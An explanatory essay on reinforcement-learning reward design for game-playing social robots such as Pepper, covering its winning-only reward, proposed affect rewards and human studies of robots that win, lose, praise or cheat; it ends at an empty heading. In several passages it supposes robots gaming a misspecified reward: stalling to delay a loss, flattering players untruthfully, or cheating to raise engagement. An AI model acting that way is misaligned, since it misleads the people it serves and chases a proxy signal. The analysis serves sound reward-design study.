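# Reward design for social robots that aim to please their partners, not only to win

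## A robot trained only to win

A social robot is a physical robot that does its work by interacting with people, through speech, gesture, gaze or shared activities such as games. Some tutor children, some give directions in shopping centres, and some just play. Writing rules for every possible exchange is laborious, so researchers often use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one and shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. Engineers write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2020) describe designing this function as perhaps the most crucial step.

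The obvious reward for a robot that plays a game is winning. That reward does not depend on whether the robot's partner, the person it plays against, is bored, annoyed or enjoying the game. One proposed remedy is to include the partner's happiness in the reward, using measurements such as a detected smile. The robot would not necessarily learn what its designers intended, because training increases the reward as they wrote it.

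In *A Data-Efficient Deep Learning Approach for Deployable Multimodal Social Robots*, Cuayáhuitl (2019) of the University of Lincoln trained Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against people. The robot had no reward for pleasing them.

### How Pepper learned the game

Reinforcement learning starts from a description of the situation, called the state. Pepper's state is a row of 73 numbers. Eighteen record which squares the robot and the human have taken, nine record when the moves happened, seven stand for commands such as gestures, and 39 stand for words that either player has just spoken. The state includes nothing about the partner's face or mood, or about earlier games.

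In each state the robot picks one of 18 actions. Nine place a mark, one for each square, and in each of these the robot says "I take this one" and moves its arm to draw. The other nine make up the conversation: a greeting, the robot's name, an invitation to play, a reply to the partner's yes, "your turn", announcements of a win, a loss and a draw, and a goodbye. Most of the actions are multimodal, meaning they combine several channels. For example, the robot says "Yes, I won!" with a happy gesture.

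After each action the program computes a reward:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot wins or is about to win | +5 |
| The robot draws or is about to draw | +1 |
| The robot repeats an action already taken | −5 |
| The robot loses or is about to lose | −5 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Pepper does not simply grab the largest immediate reward. Training seeks the largest sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards count for less:

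$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, $R_{t+2}$ the reward for the action after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count. Cuayáhuitl set it to 0.7, so a reward that arrives four actions later counts about a quarter as much as an immediate one.

Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. Pepper's policy uses a neural network that estimates, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the discounted total reward $Q(s,a)$ the robot can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts each estimate towards the reward just received plus 0.7 times the best estimate for the next state, so the value of a win spreads back from the last move to the moves that led to it.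 After training, the robot takes the available action with the highest estimate. This method, the deep Q-network, was already well known; Cuayáhuitl contributed a modified version that looks one action ahead.

Pepper learned entirely in simulation because training required thousands of games. The simulated opponent drew its spoken replies from example dialogues and chose its legal moves at random, whatever Pepper said. A kind remark therefore could not have increased Pepper's reward during training.

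### Results in simulation and in the atrium

Across 3,000 simulated test games, the best agent won or drew 99.8%, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary deep Q-network. On Ultimate Noughts and Crosses, a harder variant with 81 squares, the best figures were 98.5% for the modified method and 78.7% for the ordinary one. These are good scores, but the opponent played at random, so they are little evidence of skill against a person who is trying to win. They also count wins and draws together, and noughts and crosses between two competent players tends to end in a draw.

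Cuayáhuitl then took the robot to the atrium of a university building, where it played 130 visiting schoolchildren, prospective students and parents over four days. The robot used a policy that lacked information about when moves had happened and was slightly weaker than the 99.8% one (98.7% in simulation). Its vision was the larger problem. Pepper misread 31% of game moves on the first day, 25% on the second, 22% on the third and, after further repairs to the vision software, 10% on the fourth. It never lost a game in which it read every move correctly.

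Cuayáhuitl reports that the robot's opponents repeatedly said they were impressed, and guesses that this was because they saw a robot speak, move, write, listen and see on its own. But the opponents were passers-by, not recruited participants, and the study used no questionnaires, so it did not measure pleasure, displeasure or monotony. Visitors impressed by a talking robot on an open day could still be tired of it by the tenth game.

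### Why the reward favours dull play

The case for dullness has to come from the reward itself, and here some arithmetic helps. Take a position in which Pepper is one action away from winning. Drawing the winning mark earns 5. Now let the robot first say something friendly, as an action of its own, and draw the mark afterwards. The remark earns 0 and the win arrives one step later, so the total is

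$$0 + 0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$$

One pleasantry lowers the value of a certain win from 5 points to 3.5, a drop larger than the value of a draw. A second lowers it to 2.45, and after five the win is worth 0.84, less than an immediate draw. (These figures count only the final result and ignore the +5 for being about to win.) The discount also shrinks a loss that is one remark away from −5 to −3.5, so a robot facing certain defeat has a reason to stall.

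The same calculation can be applied to a whole game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conversational Robots Playing Games*, Cuayáhuitl used example dialogues to set up an earlier Pepper system. In these dialogues, the robot says "Hello", gives its name, asks whether the partner would like to play and then says "Nice. Let me start." The fastest possible win on the small grid takes three moves with "your turn" between them. At the start of the conversation, that win is worth 1.20 if the robot goes straight to the board and 0.29 if it goes through the four pleasantries first, so Pepper should skip them if only the reward matters.

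Pepper still greets people, because the program usually gives it few other options at that point. Before each decision, a simple statistical classifier trained on about a dozen example dialogues estimates how likely each action is in the current state. The program drops every action with a probability of 0.001 or less, but keeps legal game moves available once play is under way. The example dialogues all begin with a greeting, so Pepper does too. The reward does nothing to encourage this politeness, and without the restriction on actions it would favor curt behavior.

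Training does not always produce the behaviour that a reward favours. In the earlier Pepper system, agents got stuck in loops such as "I am Pepper", "I am Pepper", although each repetition lost them a point and delayed any win. Cuayáhuitl stopped the loops by raising the penalty from 1 to 5, hence the −5 in the later reward table. The penalty keeps a conversation coherent, but it does not stop a robot from greeting its partner in the same words in every game or saying "I take this one" every time it draws a mark.

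This reward has two faults that need different repairs. The first is that the discount discourages any remark that delays a win. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 would mostly fix this, because a remark before the winning move would then lose the robot 0.05 points instead of 1.5. Attaching the remark to the move would also mostly fix it, since saying "I take this one" while drawing adds no delay. Neither change would fix the second fault, which is that the reward doesn't depend on how the robot treats its partner. If Pepper could place its mark with a joke, a compliment or a sneer, all three would earn the same reward, and accidents of training would determine which one it used.

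An earlier version of the system did pay for conversation. Cuayáhuitl, Couly and Olalainty (2016), in *Training an Interactive Humanoid Robot Using Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught the same game to Baxter, another humanoid robot, with the reward

$$R = w \cdot BR + (1-w) \cdot DR - DL$$

where $BR$ is 5 if the robot is about to win, 1 if it is about to draw and 0 otherwise; $DR$ is the probability of the chosen action in that state, judged from ten example dialogues; $DL$ is a charge of 0.1 per action, to keep games brisk; and the weight $w$ is 0.5. A remark that the examples made almost certain therefore earned about 0.4, while one that never occurred in them lost 0.1. At the end of the game the robot received 5 for anything other than a loss.

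Baxter was rewarded for sounding like the examples, not for pleasing anyone. The seven people who tried the robot in an informal pilot did enjoy it, but Cuayáhuitl and colleagues list among the system's limitations its vocabulary of about 40 words and the fact that it plays with "the same verbalisations over and over again". One would expect this, because the standard of good conversation was ten short scripts, and a robot scored highest by sticking to them.

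### A rule that the reward cannot reach

Even if a designer replaced the reward table with one that gives a large reward when the partner is delighted, Pepper would still beat every child who left a winning square open, because of the way the modified learning method looks ahead.

Before each decision, the program tries each available action, notes its reward, and undoes it. It then removes the actions with the worst negative reward, such as those that let the opponent win. If any action wins immediately, the program discards all the others. Cuayáhuitl's reasoning is sensible enough for a competitive player, which shouldn't need thousands of games to learn to take a win it can find by looking one step ahead.

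The robot discards the other moves before it compares any estimates, so changing the reward cannot undo this. The rule also applies to the robot's random experiments during training. When a winning square is open, the robot never tries a gentler move or a remark, so it never learns what these would have earned. The remark before the winning move, valued above at 1.5 points, is therefore not available in practice. A new reward could still teach Pepper to go easy on a partner indirectly, by playing weakly in the opening and avoiding winning positions altogether. Cuayáhuitl wrote that the program could omit the other moves "unless winning is not the objective". A designer with another objective has to switch off the rule as well as rewrite the reward.

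Look-ahead is also difficult with any reward that depends on feelings. A program can work out from the rules of the game whether a cross in the corner wins, but it can't try a joke on a person and take it back if they dislike it. To rule out displeasing remarks as it rules out losing moves, it would need a model of how its particular partner is likely to react.

### The proposal to keep players happy

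Cuayáhuitl had doubts about relentless winning from early on. The long-term aim of the work was a robot that plays games with people who suffer from brain illnesses, in the hope of slowing their cognitive decline. Such a robot has to be competitive enough to make its partners think. But the paper on the earlier Pepper system also concedes that a robot that always wins "may not be the ultimate solution", that a fun and challenging game may be better, and that how often a robot should win, and when, is an open question. (Whether people mind losing to a robot is something that only experiments with players can settle.)

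In the 2019 paper, Cuayáhuitl suggests that the same learning method could train robots "that keep players as happy as possible". The robot would need more multimodal actions, so that its behaviour does not become monotonous from game to game. It would also have to track emotion-based signals, which would enter the reward function when the policy is retrained. In this kind of design, an affect signal is a measurement taken as evidence of the partner's feelings, such as a detected smile or a change in the skin's response. The affect reward is the part of the reward computed from such signals, and the task reward is the part that depends on success in the game.

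The proposal takes up only a few sentences in a list of ideas for future work. Cuayáhuitl did not build the system, choose the signals, or say how much a smile should count relative to a win.

Making this idea work on Pepper would require changes beyond those proposed. Adding actions is easy on paper, but five alternative remarks for each of the nine squares would increase the list from 18 actions to 54, and the robot would have to learn how people react to each one. Getting the robot to vary its remarks is harder, because a trained policy of this type takes the highest-valued action in each state, and Pepper's state holds no memory of earlier games. If one joke pleases people slightly more than the others, the robot will repeat it to the same partner every time it reaches that state, game after game. Choosing randomly among wordings of the same action would reduce this repetition a little.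 For the reward to produce variety, the state would have to record what the partner has already heard. It would also have to include the partner's present mood for the robot to respond to a frown. Without that, an affect reward can only teach the robot which remarks people like on average.

The signals can also be attributed to the wrong cause. On the first day in the atrium, Pepper misread nearly a third of the moves. If a camera had caught a visitor frowning, it would have recorded displeasure, and the program would have attributed it to whatever the robot had just done or said. But the visitor might equally have been frowning because the robot had mistaken a cross for an empty square.

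### Whose emotions

Research on "emotion" in reinforcement learning often concerns emotions that engineers simulate inside the robot, rather than those of its partner. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers in this tradition. In one early example, by Gadanho and Hallam, the robot has internal variables with names such as hunger and pain. Hunger rises while the robot goes without resources, and pain rises when it bumps into things. The program then derives happiness from falling hunger, sadness from low energy and fear from collisions.

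Many of these systems feed the simulated emotion back into learning by adding a term to the reward:

$$r_t = \tilde{r}_t + r_t^{\Delta}$$

Here $\tilde{r}_t$ is the ordinary external reward and $r_t^{\Delta}$ is the internal one. A common choice for $r_t^{\Delta}$ is the drop in the robot's overall need since the previous step, so finding food earns internal reward only when the robot is hungry.

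Adding a robot's hunger to its task reward has the same form as adding an affect reward for a partner's happiness, but the added number comes from a different source. Engineers define the robot's hunger, so the program can read it exactly, whereas a partner's happiness exists independently of the robot, which has to infer it from outward signs and may get it wrong. Akalin and Loutfi make the same distinction in their survey, which sorts social robots by whether their reward comes from feedback from people, the robot's own internal state, or task performance. Pepper's reward depends only on task performance. Cuayáhuitl's proposal would add feedback from people, which most of the surveyed studies already use in some form.

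Moerland and colleagues call the use of human emotion as a teaching signal "a related but clearly distinct topic" and leave it aside. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some robots detect a person's emotion and set their own simulated emotion to match. If that emotion then influences what the robot learns, the person is in effect teaching it.

Systems that respond to the partner's emotions also differ in how they use them, and this difference matters more for the proposal. Broekens, who co-wrote the survey with two others, found in 2007 that emotional feedback from a person sped up an agent's learning of a simple task on a grid. There, the person's expression served as feedback on how well the agent was doing at another task. The survey treats programs that use reinforcement learning to steer a person's emotional state as a different setting, and keeping players as happy as possible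 belongs in that group. An agent that has learned its task no longer needs smiles to mark correct moves, but a robot whose goal is the smile itself is rewarded for any way of producing one, whether or not the partner is enjoying the game.

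## Experiments on playing with robots that win, lose, compete or talk

Only experiments on people can test Cuayáhuitl's doubt about a robot that always wins. Researchers have varied how well a robot performs, whose side it is on and what it says, and then asked its partners how they felt. The robots did not learn from the answers, but the answers suggest which behaviour an affect reward would favour in a robot that did.

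### A faster robot gains respect and loses liking

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, had 60 people from a student pool compete against a robot arm in ten two-minute rounds. In a deliberately dull task, the person and the arm each counted the Gs in one 20-letter string after another, earning a point each time they put a block in the bin with the matching number. The experimenters drew the arm's speed at random for every round, which gave it final scores from about 5 to 45, while people averaged 20.

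Each round had a cash prize of up to $3.80. The two scores determined the person's chance of winning it:

$$p = \frac{e_h - e_r + 50}{100}$$

Here $e_h$ is the person's score and $e_r$ is the robot's. Someone with 20 points had a 65% chance of winning the money against the slowest robot and a 25% chance against the fastest, so no robot was certain to win.

After each round, people answered three questions about how competent the robot was, how much they liked it and how confident they felt in their own ability. Because everyone encountered both slow and fast versions of the arm, the researchers could compare each person's answers across rounds.

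| Measure | Scale | Change when the robot's score rises from 5 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence | 1 to 5 | +1.6 |
| Liking of the robot | 1 to 5 | −0.6 |
| Confidence in one's own ability | 1 to 7 | −0.9 |
| Person's own score | average 20.4 | −1.7 |

(The first three changes are the estimated effect of one robot point multiplied by 40.) Liking fell modestly, by a little over half a step on a five-step scale. Effort fell even less, by about 8%. People also became less confident in their ability to count letters because the robot beside them counted faster. Oddly, this effect hardly shrank when the researchers held the person's own score constant.

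If the liking ratings had been the arm's reward, training would have pushed it towards its lowest speed, where people liked it best and thought it least competent.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a game, because Kshirsagar and colleagues wanted to study rote work and considered engaging games a poor stand-in for it. A synthetic voice also read out the person's chance of winning every five seconds, which several people found distracting. One participant called the arm "just a prop" next to a rising counter. A single question about liking can't separate dislike of the robot from annoyance at a round that was going badly.

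### Games in which losing seems to matter less

In *Robot as teammate vs. opponent in video gaming*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2011) had participants play a video game with either a person or a robot, as teammate or opponent, and either win or lose. They found no psychological effect of the result or the robot's role on the players. This does not prove that losing is harmless, because an experiment that divides its participants into eight groups can easily miss a modest effect. But if people strongly resented losing, the experiment would probably have shown it.

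The type of partner did make a difference. People enjoyed the game more with a human, although they found it easier with the robot. This agrees with a larger body of work on computer opponents. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) reviewed 20 studies of human and computer opponents, pooled the results of nine, and found that people enjoyed playing against a computer less, by a medium-to-large margin. A robot with a body differs from a program on a screen, but some of the lower enjoyment with a robot may still come from people knowing that it is a machine, and a better reward for its moves and remarks would not change that.

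A robot trained to beat people can also be fun. In *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction*, Yang, Habibi and colleagues (2022) built a fencing game in which the person scores by holding a bat inside a target area while a two-armed PR2 robot tries to block it. In the last stage of training, the robot's only objective was the game score, much like Pepper's. Sixteen people played 20 games each, five against each of four versions of the robot. Of the participants, 87.5% agreed that such games were entertaining and 81% that a competitive robot would be a desirable exercise companion.

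The researchers had expected players to figure out an opponent whose style didn't change within five games, so they had prepared versions with different fencing styles and could switch between them to keep the game hard. Players enjoyed the games even though they made no significant progress against any version, which left little progress for a switch to interrupt.

That study did not compare its robot with a gentler one, but a second study came closer to doing so. Ten people played ten games against a trained robot and ten against a scripted one, which simply moved its bat between the target and the nearest point of the person's bat. The trained robot was somewhat harder to beat (people averaged 349 points against it and 384 against the scripted one), and learning to play against it was much harder, with scores rising by about 16 points per game compared with 30 against the scripted robot.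 Yet people gave very similar answers about both robots on most of the questionnaire, which covered enjoyment among other things. With ten players, only a large difference would have shown up.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that players of every skill level and win rate agreed that the robot was "fun" and "engaging", and disagreed that it was "annoying" or "frustrating". Weaker players found it more challenging but otherwise felt much the same. The researchers did not control whether the robot won or lost, however. Players who beat it tended to be more skilled and to have noticed its weakness against underspin, so winners and losers differed in more than the result.

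The most likely reason for the contrast with the letter-counting task is that fencing and table tennis offer something besides the prize. A fast opponent in a counting race mostly lowers the player's chance of being paid, while one in table tennis also gives the player something to do.

### Losing on purpose

Video game designers have long made their characters worse than they could be. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) describes the game developer Liden's rules of thumb that an enemy should move before it fires and miss with its first shot. This gives the player time to notice the attack and see where it comes from. These deliberate errors make a fight playable, but they don't go as far as letting the player win.

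*Should robots win or lose?* (Balkibekov, Meiirbekov and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test of deliberate losing by a robot. The robot played a language game with 76 children aged six to ten, in the role of a fellow learner of English, and was programmed either to always win or to always lose. The children's English vocabulary improved significantly more with the losing robot.

The vocabulary result does not show that children prefer a robot that loses. The difference in ratings that Balkibekov and colleagues report was between girls and boys, with girls rating the game more highly whichever way the robot played. The experiment also compared only the two extremes. Cuayáhuitl had asked how often a robot should win, and a robot that wins half its games, or wins narrowly, might do better than either.

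A handicap is a milder and more open form of help. In *Facilitative Agents with Deliberate Handicaps in Traditional Competitive Games for Improved Playability* (Mitarai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the small humanoid Nao hosted a virtual-reality version of a Japanese children's game in which the player advances while a character's back is turned and freezes when it looks round. Twelve pairs of friends competed for the fastest time. In six pairs, Nao told the loser of each round about a keyboard they could use to throw obstacles in the other player's way. In the other six, both players could do this from the start. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines.

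The survey found no significant difference between the conditions on any question, and both groups enjoyed the game. Some players without the handicap said they did not feel frustrated by defeat or determined to win the next round, while no one with it did. Mitarai and colleagues take this as a hint that handicaps preserve motivation, but six pairs in each condition are too few to show more than that. One of the 24 players complained about obstacles that an opponent had placed in a game the player lost, so a tool that keeps one person interested can spoil the game for another.

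A partner may think a robot is losing on purpose even when it isn't. After the letter-counting experiment, one participant told Kshirsagar and colleagues that "it was obvious when the robot was 'going easy' on me," but the robot's speed was random. A slow robot can evidently seem condescending, or perhaps kind; it isn't clear from the remark which. Most participants didn't think of the arm in such terms. A humanoid that talks would probably invite more of these guesses. None of these experiments compares people who spotted a deliberate loss with people who missed it. If a robot learned to lose because losing raised its affect reward, its success would depend on how differently those two groups react.

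### On the same side or against each other

A designer who wants to spare people defeat can also put the robot on their team. Inal, Mishra and De (2026) had people throw paper balls into a bin, either with Pepper or against it, and varied who threw first. Norwegian SciTech News reports in *Can Pepper the robot be a good playmate?* that the players enjoyed the cooperative game most. But many found competition more exciting and motivating, particularly when they threw first, and some admitted that seeing Pepper miss was especially satisfying.

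Players were more frustrated when Pepper started a competitive game. They disliked its stiff movements, its long pauses before each throw and its slightly overeager attempts to win, and some compared the experience to playing against an "overworked printer with arms". Norwegian SciTech News gives neither the number of players nor the size of the differences, so its account supports little more than the direction of these effects. If the direction is right, the noughts-and-crosses robot's scripted opening, "Nice. Let me start", was less welcome than letting the player start.

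The wider evidence leans towards cooperation but is inconsistent. In *Online gaming with robots vs. computers as allies vs. opponents* (2012), people enjoyed a video game more with an ally than with an opponent, whether the other player was a robot or a computer. The study by Park and colleagues described above found no effect of the robot's role. In an older experiment by Mutlu and colleagues, as summarised by Kshirsagar and colleagues, men were more engaged in the task when they competed with the humanoid robot ASIMO than when they cooperated with it, but they found it less socially desirable.

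A competitive game differs from a cooperative one in many ways at once, which is a problem for such comparisons. Tutul and Buchem isolated competition more cleanly in *Sound-Driven Turn-Taking in Robot-Assisted Quizzes*. Pepper was the quizmaster for 60 students in teams of five. In one condition the teams raced to press a buzzer for the right to answer, and in the other they took turns. Pepper's speech, gestures and music were the same in both, as were the points and badges.

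The students who raced reported more tension and annoyance (2.61 against 1.69 on a five-point scale) and less positive feeling (3.38 against 4.05). Most researchers would call both differences large, with Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) at 0.90 and −0.79. The students who raced also found the quiz slightly more challenging, though that difference could be due to chance.

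Two things weaken the result. Each condition had 30 students in three sessions of ten, and students who share a room and a rival team do not give independent answers. The buzzer system also made mistakes, and students complained when "the robot picked the wrong team", so some of the extra annoyance was with faulty software. The same may have been true when Pepper misread the board in the atrium.

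### What the robot says

A robot's manner can affect people even when its play stays the same. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues had 40 people each play 35 rounds of a game against the robot Pepper. In each round, the player picks one of eight gates after seeing on a screen how likely each is to be guarded. An unguarded gate earns a reward and a guarded one brings a penalty. Pepper played the best available strategy against everyone, but it encouraged half the players with remarks such as "I have to say you are a great player" and told the other half that they were terrible players.

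The remarks had nothing to do with how anyone was playing, and players saw their results only at the end, so they could not easily check whether the remarks were true. Those who heard encouragement liked the activity more (p = 0.008) and felt happier afterwards (p = 0.037). Converted to correlations, these effects are moderate, at about 0.42 and 0.33. The players' results cannot explain the effects, because 15 of the 20 encouraged players won, as did 16 of the 20 discouraged players. Because there was no silent robot for comparison, the gap could mean that praise lifted people's mood, that insults lowered it, or both.

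This result supports the idea that a robot's manner matters, but it also shows a risk in rewarding it. A robot trained on its partners' mood in this game would learn to call everyone brilliant, because the praise worked without being true and the reward would give the robot no incentive to be truthful.

Roth and colleagues also conclude that discouragement made people play less rationally. They assume that a player picks gate $c$ with probability

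$$q_c = \frac{e^{\lambda U_c}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

where $U_c$ is the gate's expected value and $\lambda$ measures how closely choices follow value. At $\lambda = 0$ the player picks at random. The best fit was 0.58 for encouraged players and 0.51 for discouraged ones. Given two gates whose values differ by one point, an encouraged player would be 1.79 times as likely to pick the better gate as the worse, and a discouraged player 1.66 times. That is a small difference, and it does not hold throughout the data. Among the roughly ten people who later returned for a second session with the opposite kind of remarks, the first-session figures ran the other way, at 0.23 with encouragement and 0.39 without. The effect on mood has better support than the effect on play.

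Twelve of the 40 players, including four in the encouraging condition, thought that Pepper was trying to distract them by talking. One player compared the experience to doing homework while a friend kept talking.

Cuayáhuitl proposed more multimodal actions as well as kinder ones. The most striking results for multimodal actions come from *Evaluating Intrinsic Motivation in Robot-Supported Quiz-Based Learning* (Tutul, Buchem and colleagues, 2026). In its quiz, Pepper used music, gestures and speech with one group of 24 students and speech alone with another 24. The multimodal group reported far more interest and enjoyment ($d$ = 3.11) and effort ($d$ = 4.59), but also more pressure ($d$ = 1.95).

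Effects this large are suspicious. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 3.11 means that the average student in one group enjoyed the quiz more than 99.9% of the other group did. Pepper's expressiveness was also not the only difference between the groups. The multimodal group had buzzers, points and badges, while the speech-only group took turns without them, so the experiment does not show how much of the enjoyment came from the robot's gestures.

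The buzzer quiz by Tutul and Buchem offers a little evidence about what made the multimodal quiz enjoyable. Both groups in the buzzer quiz had the music, gestures and badges, and racing for the buzzer was associated with less positive feeling. So the enjoyment of the multimodal quiz probably came from some mixture of music, gestures and badges rather than from the buzzers. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different questionnaires, and because buzzer detection seems to have worked better in the multimodal quiz, where it was 98% accurate in pilot sessions.

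### Repetition

The other reason to give a robot more actions was to keep it from becoming monotonous, but the evidence for this is limited. In the second fencing study by Yang and colleagues, four of the ten players described the scripted robot as repetitive or predictable, and two said the trained robot's behaviour was diverse. Seven thought the trained robot was more intelligent. But the players rated the two robots about equally on most other questions, so noticing the repetition did not seem to spoil the game.

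Repetition had little time to drive people away in these studies. A fencing game lasted 20 seconds, and all 20 games together came to less than seven minutes of play. The quizzes were longer, at 40 minutes in the buzzer study, and Pepper used stock phrases such as "Correct! Great job!" The students nevertheless called its gestures and music fun and motivating, but none of them had dealt with a humanoid robot before. People who meet a robot once can report that it repeats itself, but only sessions repeated over several weeks can show whether the repetition drives them away. An affect reward gathered from first meetings has the same gap, because it would record people's pleasure at a new joke but not their reaction to hearing it for the tenth time.

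### Attention without enjoyment

Robots can hold people's attention by behaving in ways no one would want to reward. Short and colleagues had a robot play rock-paper-scissors with people, sometimes cheating. According to Kshirsagar and colleagues' summary, people were more engaged when the robot cheated and more inclined to think it had a mind. A reward for engagement alone would therefore have favoured cheating over fair play.

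Bodily arousal is just as ambiguous. In the first fencing study, players' hearts almost always beat faster than at rest, which Yang and colleagues reasonably count as a success for an exercise game. The sets of games with higher average heart rates were the ones people described as motivating and mentally demanding, but also frustrating and intimidating.

*Exploring task and social engagement in companion social robots* (Ravandi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest separation between feedback on performance and talk about feelings, using a robot that was not an opponent. In the study, 58 engineering students did a memory task in three blocks of eight trials, with Furhat, a robot with an expressive face, beside the screen. After each block, Furhat spoke about the student's performance ("You got X out of eight trials correct this time"), about feelings ("I hope you still feel happy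 playing the game!"), or about both. The first block served as a baseline because students had not yet heard this feedback, and the groups did not differ reliably in eye contact or accuracy during that block.

In the later blocks, students whose robot talked about feelings looked at it in an average of 1.3 to 2.8 trials out of eight, depending on the block and the difficulty. Students whose robot talked about their performance looked at it in 0.4 to 1.0. But the feelings group's accuracy fell from 68% in the baseline to 63%, while the performance group's rose from 68% to 77%. Ravandi and colleagues found no difference between the kinds of feedback in the pleasantness of students' facial expressions, which software estimated from video, or in students' ratings of their own mood.

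Students also looked at Furhat more often after a wrong answer (26% of trials) than after a right one (16%). A reward for eye contact would therefore have favoured questions about feelings, and perhaps trials that students got wrong, although there was no sign that either made them happier.

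## Ways to write a partner's feelings into the reward

A designer who wants a robot to learn from its partners' reactions has to turn those reactions into a number and decide how to combine that number with the game score. With the same camera and the same smiles, one way of combining the two rewards the robot for choosing friendlier remarks, while another rewards it for refusing to finish the game.

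### Explicit and implicit feedback

Akalin and Loutfi divide feedback from people into two kinds. People give explicit feedback on purpose, through a button, a rating or a touch sensor, and the program receives a clean number. Software infers implicit feedback from smiles, laughter, gaze or posture, so the partner doesn't have to do anything extra, but the number is noisy. Of the 24 entries in their table of robots that learn from people, 15 use implicit feedback.

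The survey has no category for rewards that mix such feedback with task performance, as Cuayáhuitl's would. It puts a team of drink-serving robots under task performance, although half of their reward represents the customer's satisfaction. It does the same with Brian 2.0, a robot that helps people with a memory game and earns reward for reducing the player's stress. Readers have to check the formula to see how much a robot's reward depends on feelings.

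Akalin and Loutfi recommend mixing kinds of reward because people's expressions change slowly. A robot that learns from expressions alone may act many times before it receives any informative reward.

### A general-purpose score for feelings

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposes one score that any social robot could use, the Social Reward Function. The idea is to copy the social perception that people seem to be born with, since this should vary little between cultures. The score relies mainly on simple facial expressions, with some weight on tone of voice:

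$$r = k_F\,(w_F \cdot x_F) + k_S\,(w_S \cdot x_S)$$

Here $x_F$ lists how strongly the software detects each emotion in the face, $w_F$ lists how desirable each emotion is, and $k_F$ sets how much the face counts. The terms marked $S$ do the same for speech. The version that Kingsford tested also rewards the mere presence of a person. The designer chooses all the weights, and so must still decide, for example, how bad surprise is.

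Kingsford tested the score on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube videos of interviews, debates, people crying and similar scenes. Each clip had a human label from −2 to 2 for how much a robot should be rewarded for having caused the scene. The score correlated with the labels at 0.491, so it accounts for about 24% of their variation. The face alone gave 0.486 and the voice alone 0.142, so the voice added almost nothing to the face.

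This is weak support for using the score to train a robot. No robot took part, because COVID restrictions ruled out experiments and Kingsford found no suitable recordings of people with robots. The clips also differed greatly from one another, and telling a weeping stranger from a cheerful one is much easier than telling which of two remarks the same opponent liked better. The largest errors came from neutral scenes with high arousal (intense feeling of any kind), which the software tended to classify as anger or fear, and a close game would produce many such scenes.

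### Adding the two scores

The simplest way to combine winning with feelings is a weighted sum:

$$r = (1-w)\,T + w\,A$$

$T$ is the task reward, $A$ is the affect reward, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. For example, $T$ could use Pepper's rewards of 5 for a win, 1 for a draw and −5 for a loss, with affect running from −1 (miserable) to 1 (delighted).

Suppose that the partner would end the game one point happier after a draw than after losing to the robot. The draw costs the robot 4 points of task reward and brings 1 point of affect, so it's the better result when

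$$w \times 1 > (1-w) \times 4$$

or whenever $w$ exceeds 0.8. If the robot has to lose outright to gain that point, it gives up 10 points of task reward, and $w$ has to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. A designer who chose 0.5 in order to treat winning and happiness equally would get a robot that still takes every win it can.

The weight means nothing apart from the scales. If the affect software reports the same smiles on a wider scale, the thresholds collapse:

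| Affect scale | Gain in affect | A draw beats a win when $w$ exceeds | A loss beats a win when $w$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| −10 to 10 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| −100 to 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The software's range in practice matters more than the range in its manual. In Kingsford's test, clips with the best label averaged 0.215 and clips with the worst averaged −0.258. If going from a defeat to a draw moved the partner across that whole gap, $w$ would have to exceed 0.89 for the robot to prefer the draw.

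The influence of affect on the reward also depends on how often the program counts it. A win earns its 5 points once, but a camera can score the same smile after every action, and ten readings add ten times as much affect as one, before discounting. With ratings, the affect term can shrink instead. Akalin and Loutfi report that people give feedback less often as training goes on, because they get bored or tired. If the program counts a missing rating as zero, the robot drifts back towards playing only to win, even though $w$ hasn't changed.

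Dividing the formula by $1-w$ gives an equivalent reward that is easier to think about:

$$r = T + \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

$\lambda$ is how many points of task reward one point of affect is worth. The two thresholds, 0.8 and 0.91, correspond to $\lambda = 4$, the gap between a win and a draw, and $\lambda = 10$, the gap between a win and a loss.

Robots with weighted rewards use very different weights. According to Akalin and Loutfi, the drinks-serving robots average task completion and customer satisfaction. A robot bartender by Keizer and colleagues earned 350 for completing a customer's order and lost 2 while a customer was ready to order but not being attended to, with smaller penalties for slow service and rudeness. If the penalty for ignoring a customer applies at every step, the robot can ignore someone for 175 steps before it cancels the reward for one order.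 None of these numbers measures what a customer feels, since waiting is only a proxy for annoyance.

A weighted sum probably changes the robot's manner at a much lower weight on affect than it takes to change its play. If Pepper can attach any of five remarks to the same winning move, choosing the most pleasant one doesn't reduce the task reward, so any weight above zero favours it. Losing does reduce the task reward. In the letter-counting experiment, people liked the slowest arm about 0.6 points more than the fastest on a scale from 1 to 5, which comes to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. If losing to a robot made a similar difference, $w$ would have to exceed 0.97 before deliberate losing became worthwhile. So with affect on this scale, designers should worry about flattery before deliberate losing, which may never appear.

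### Setting a floor

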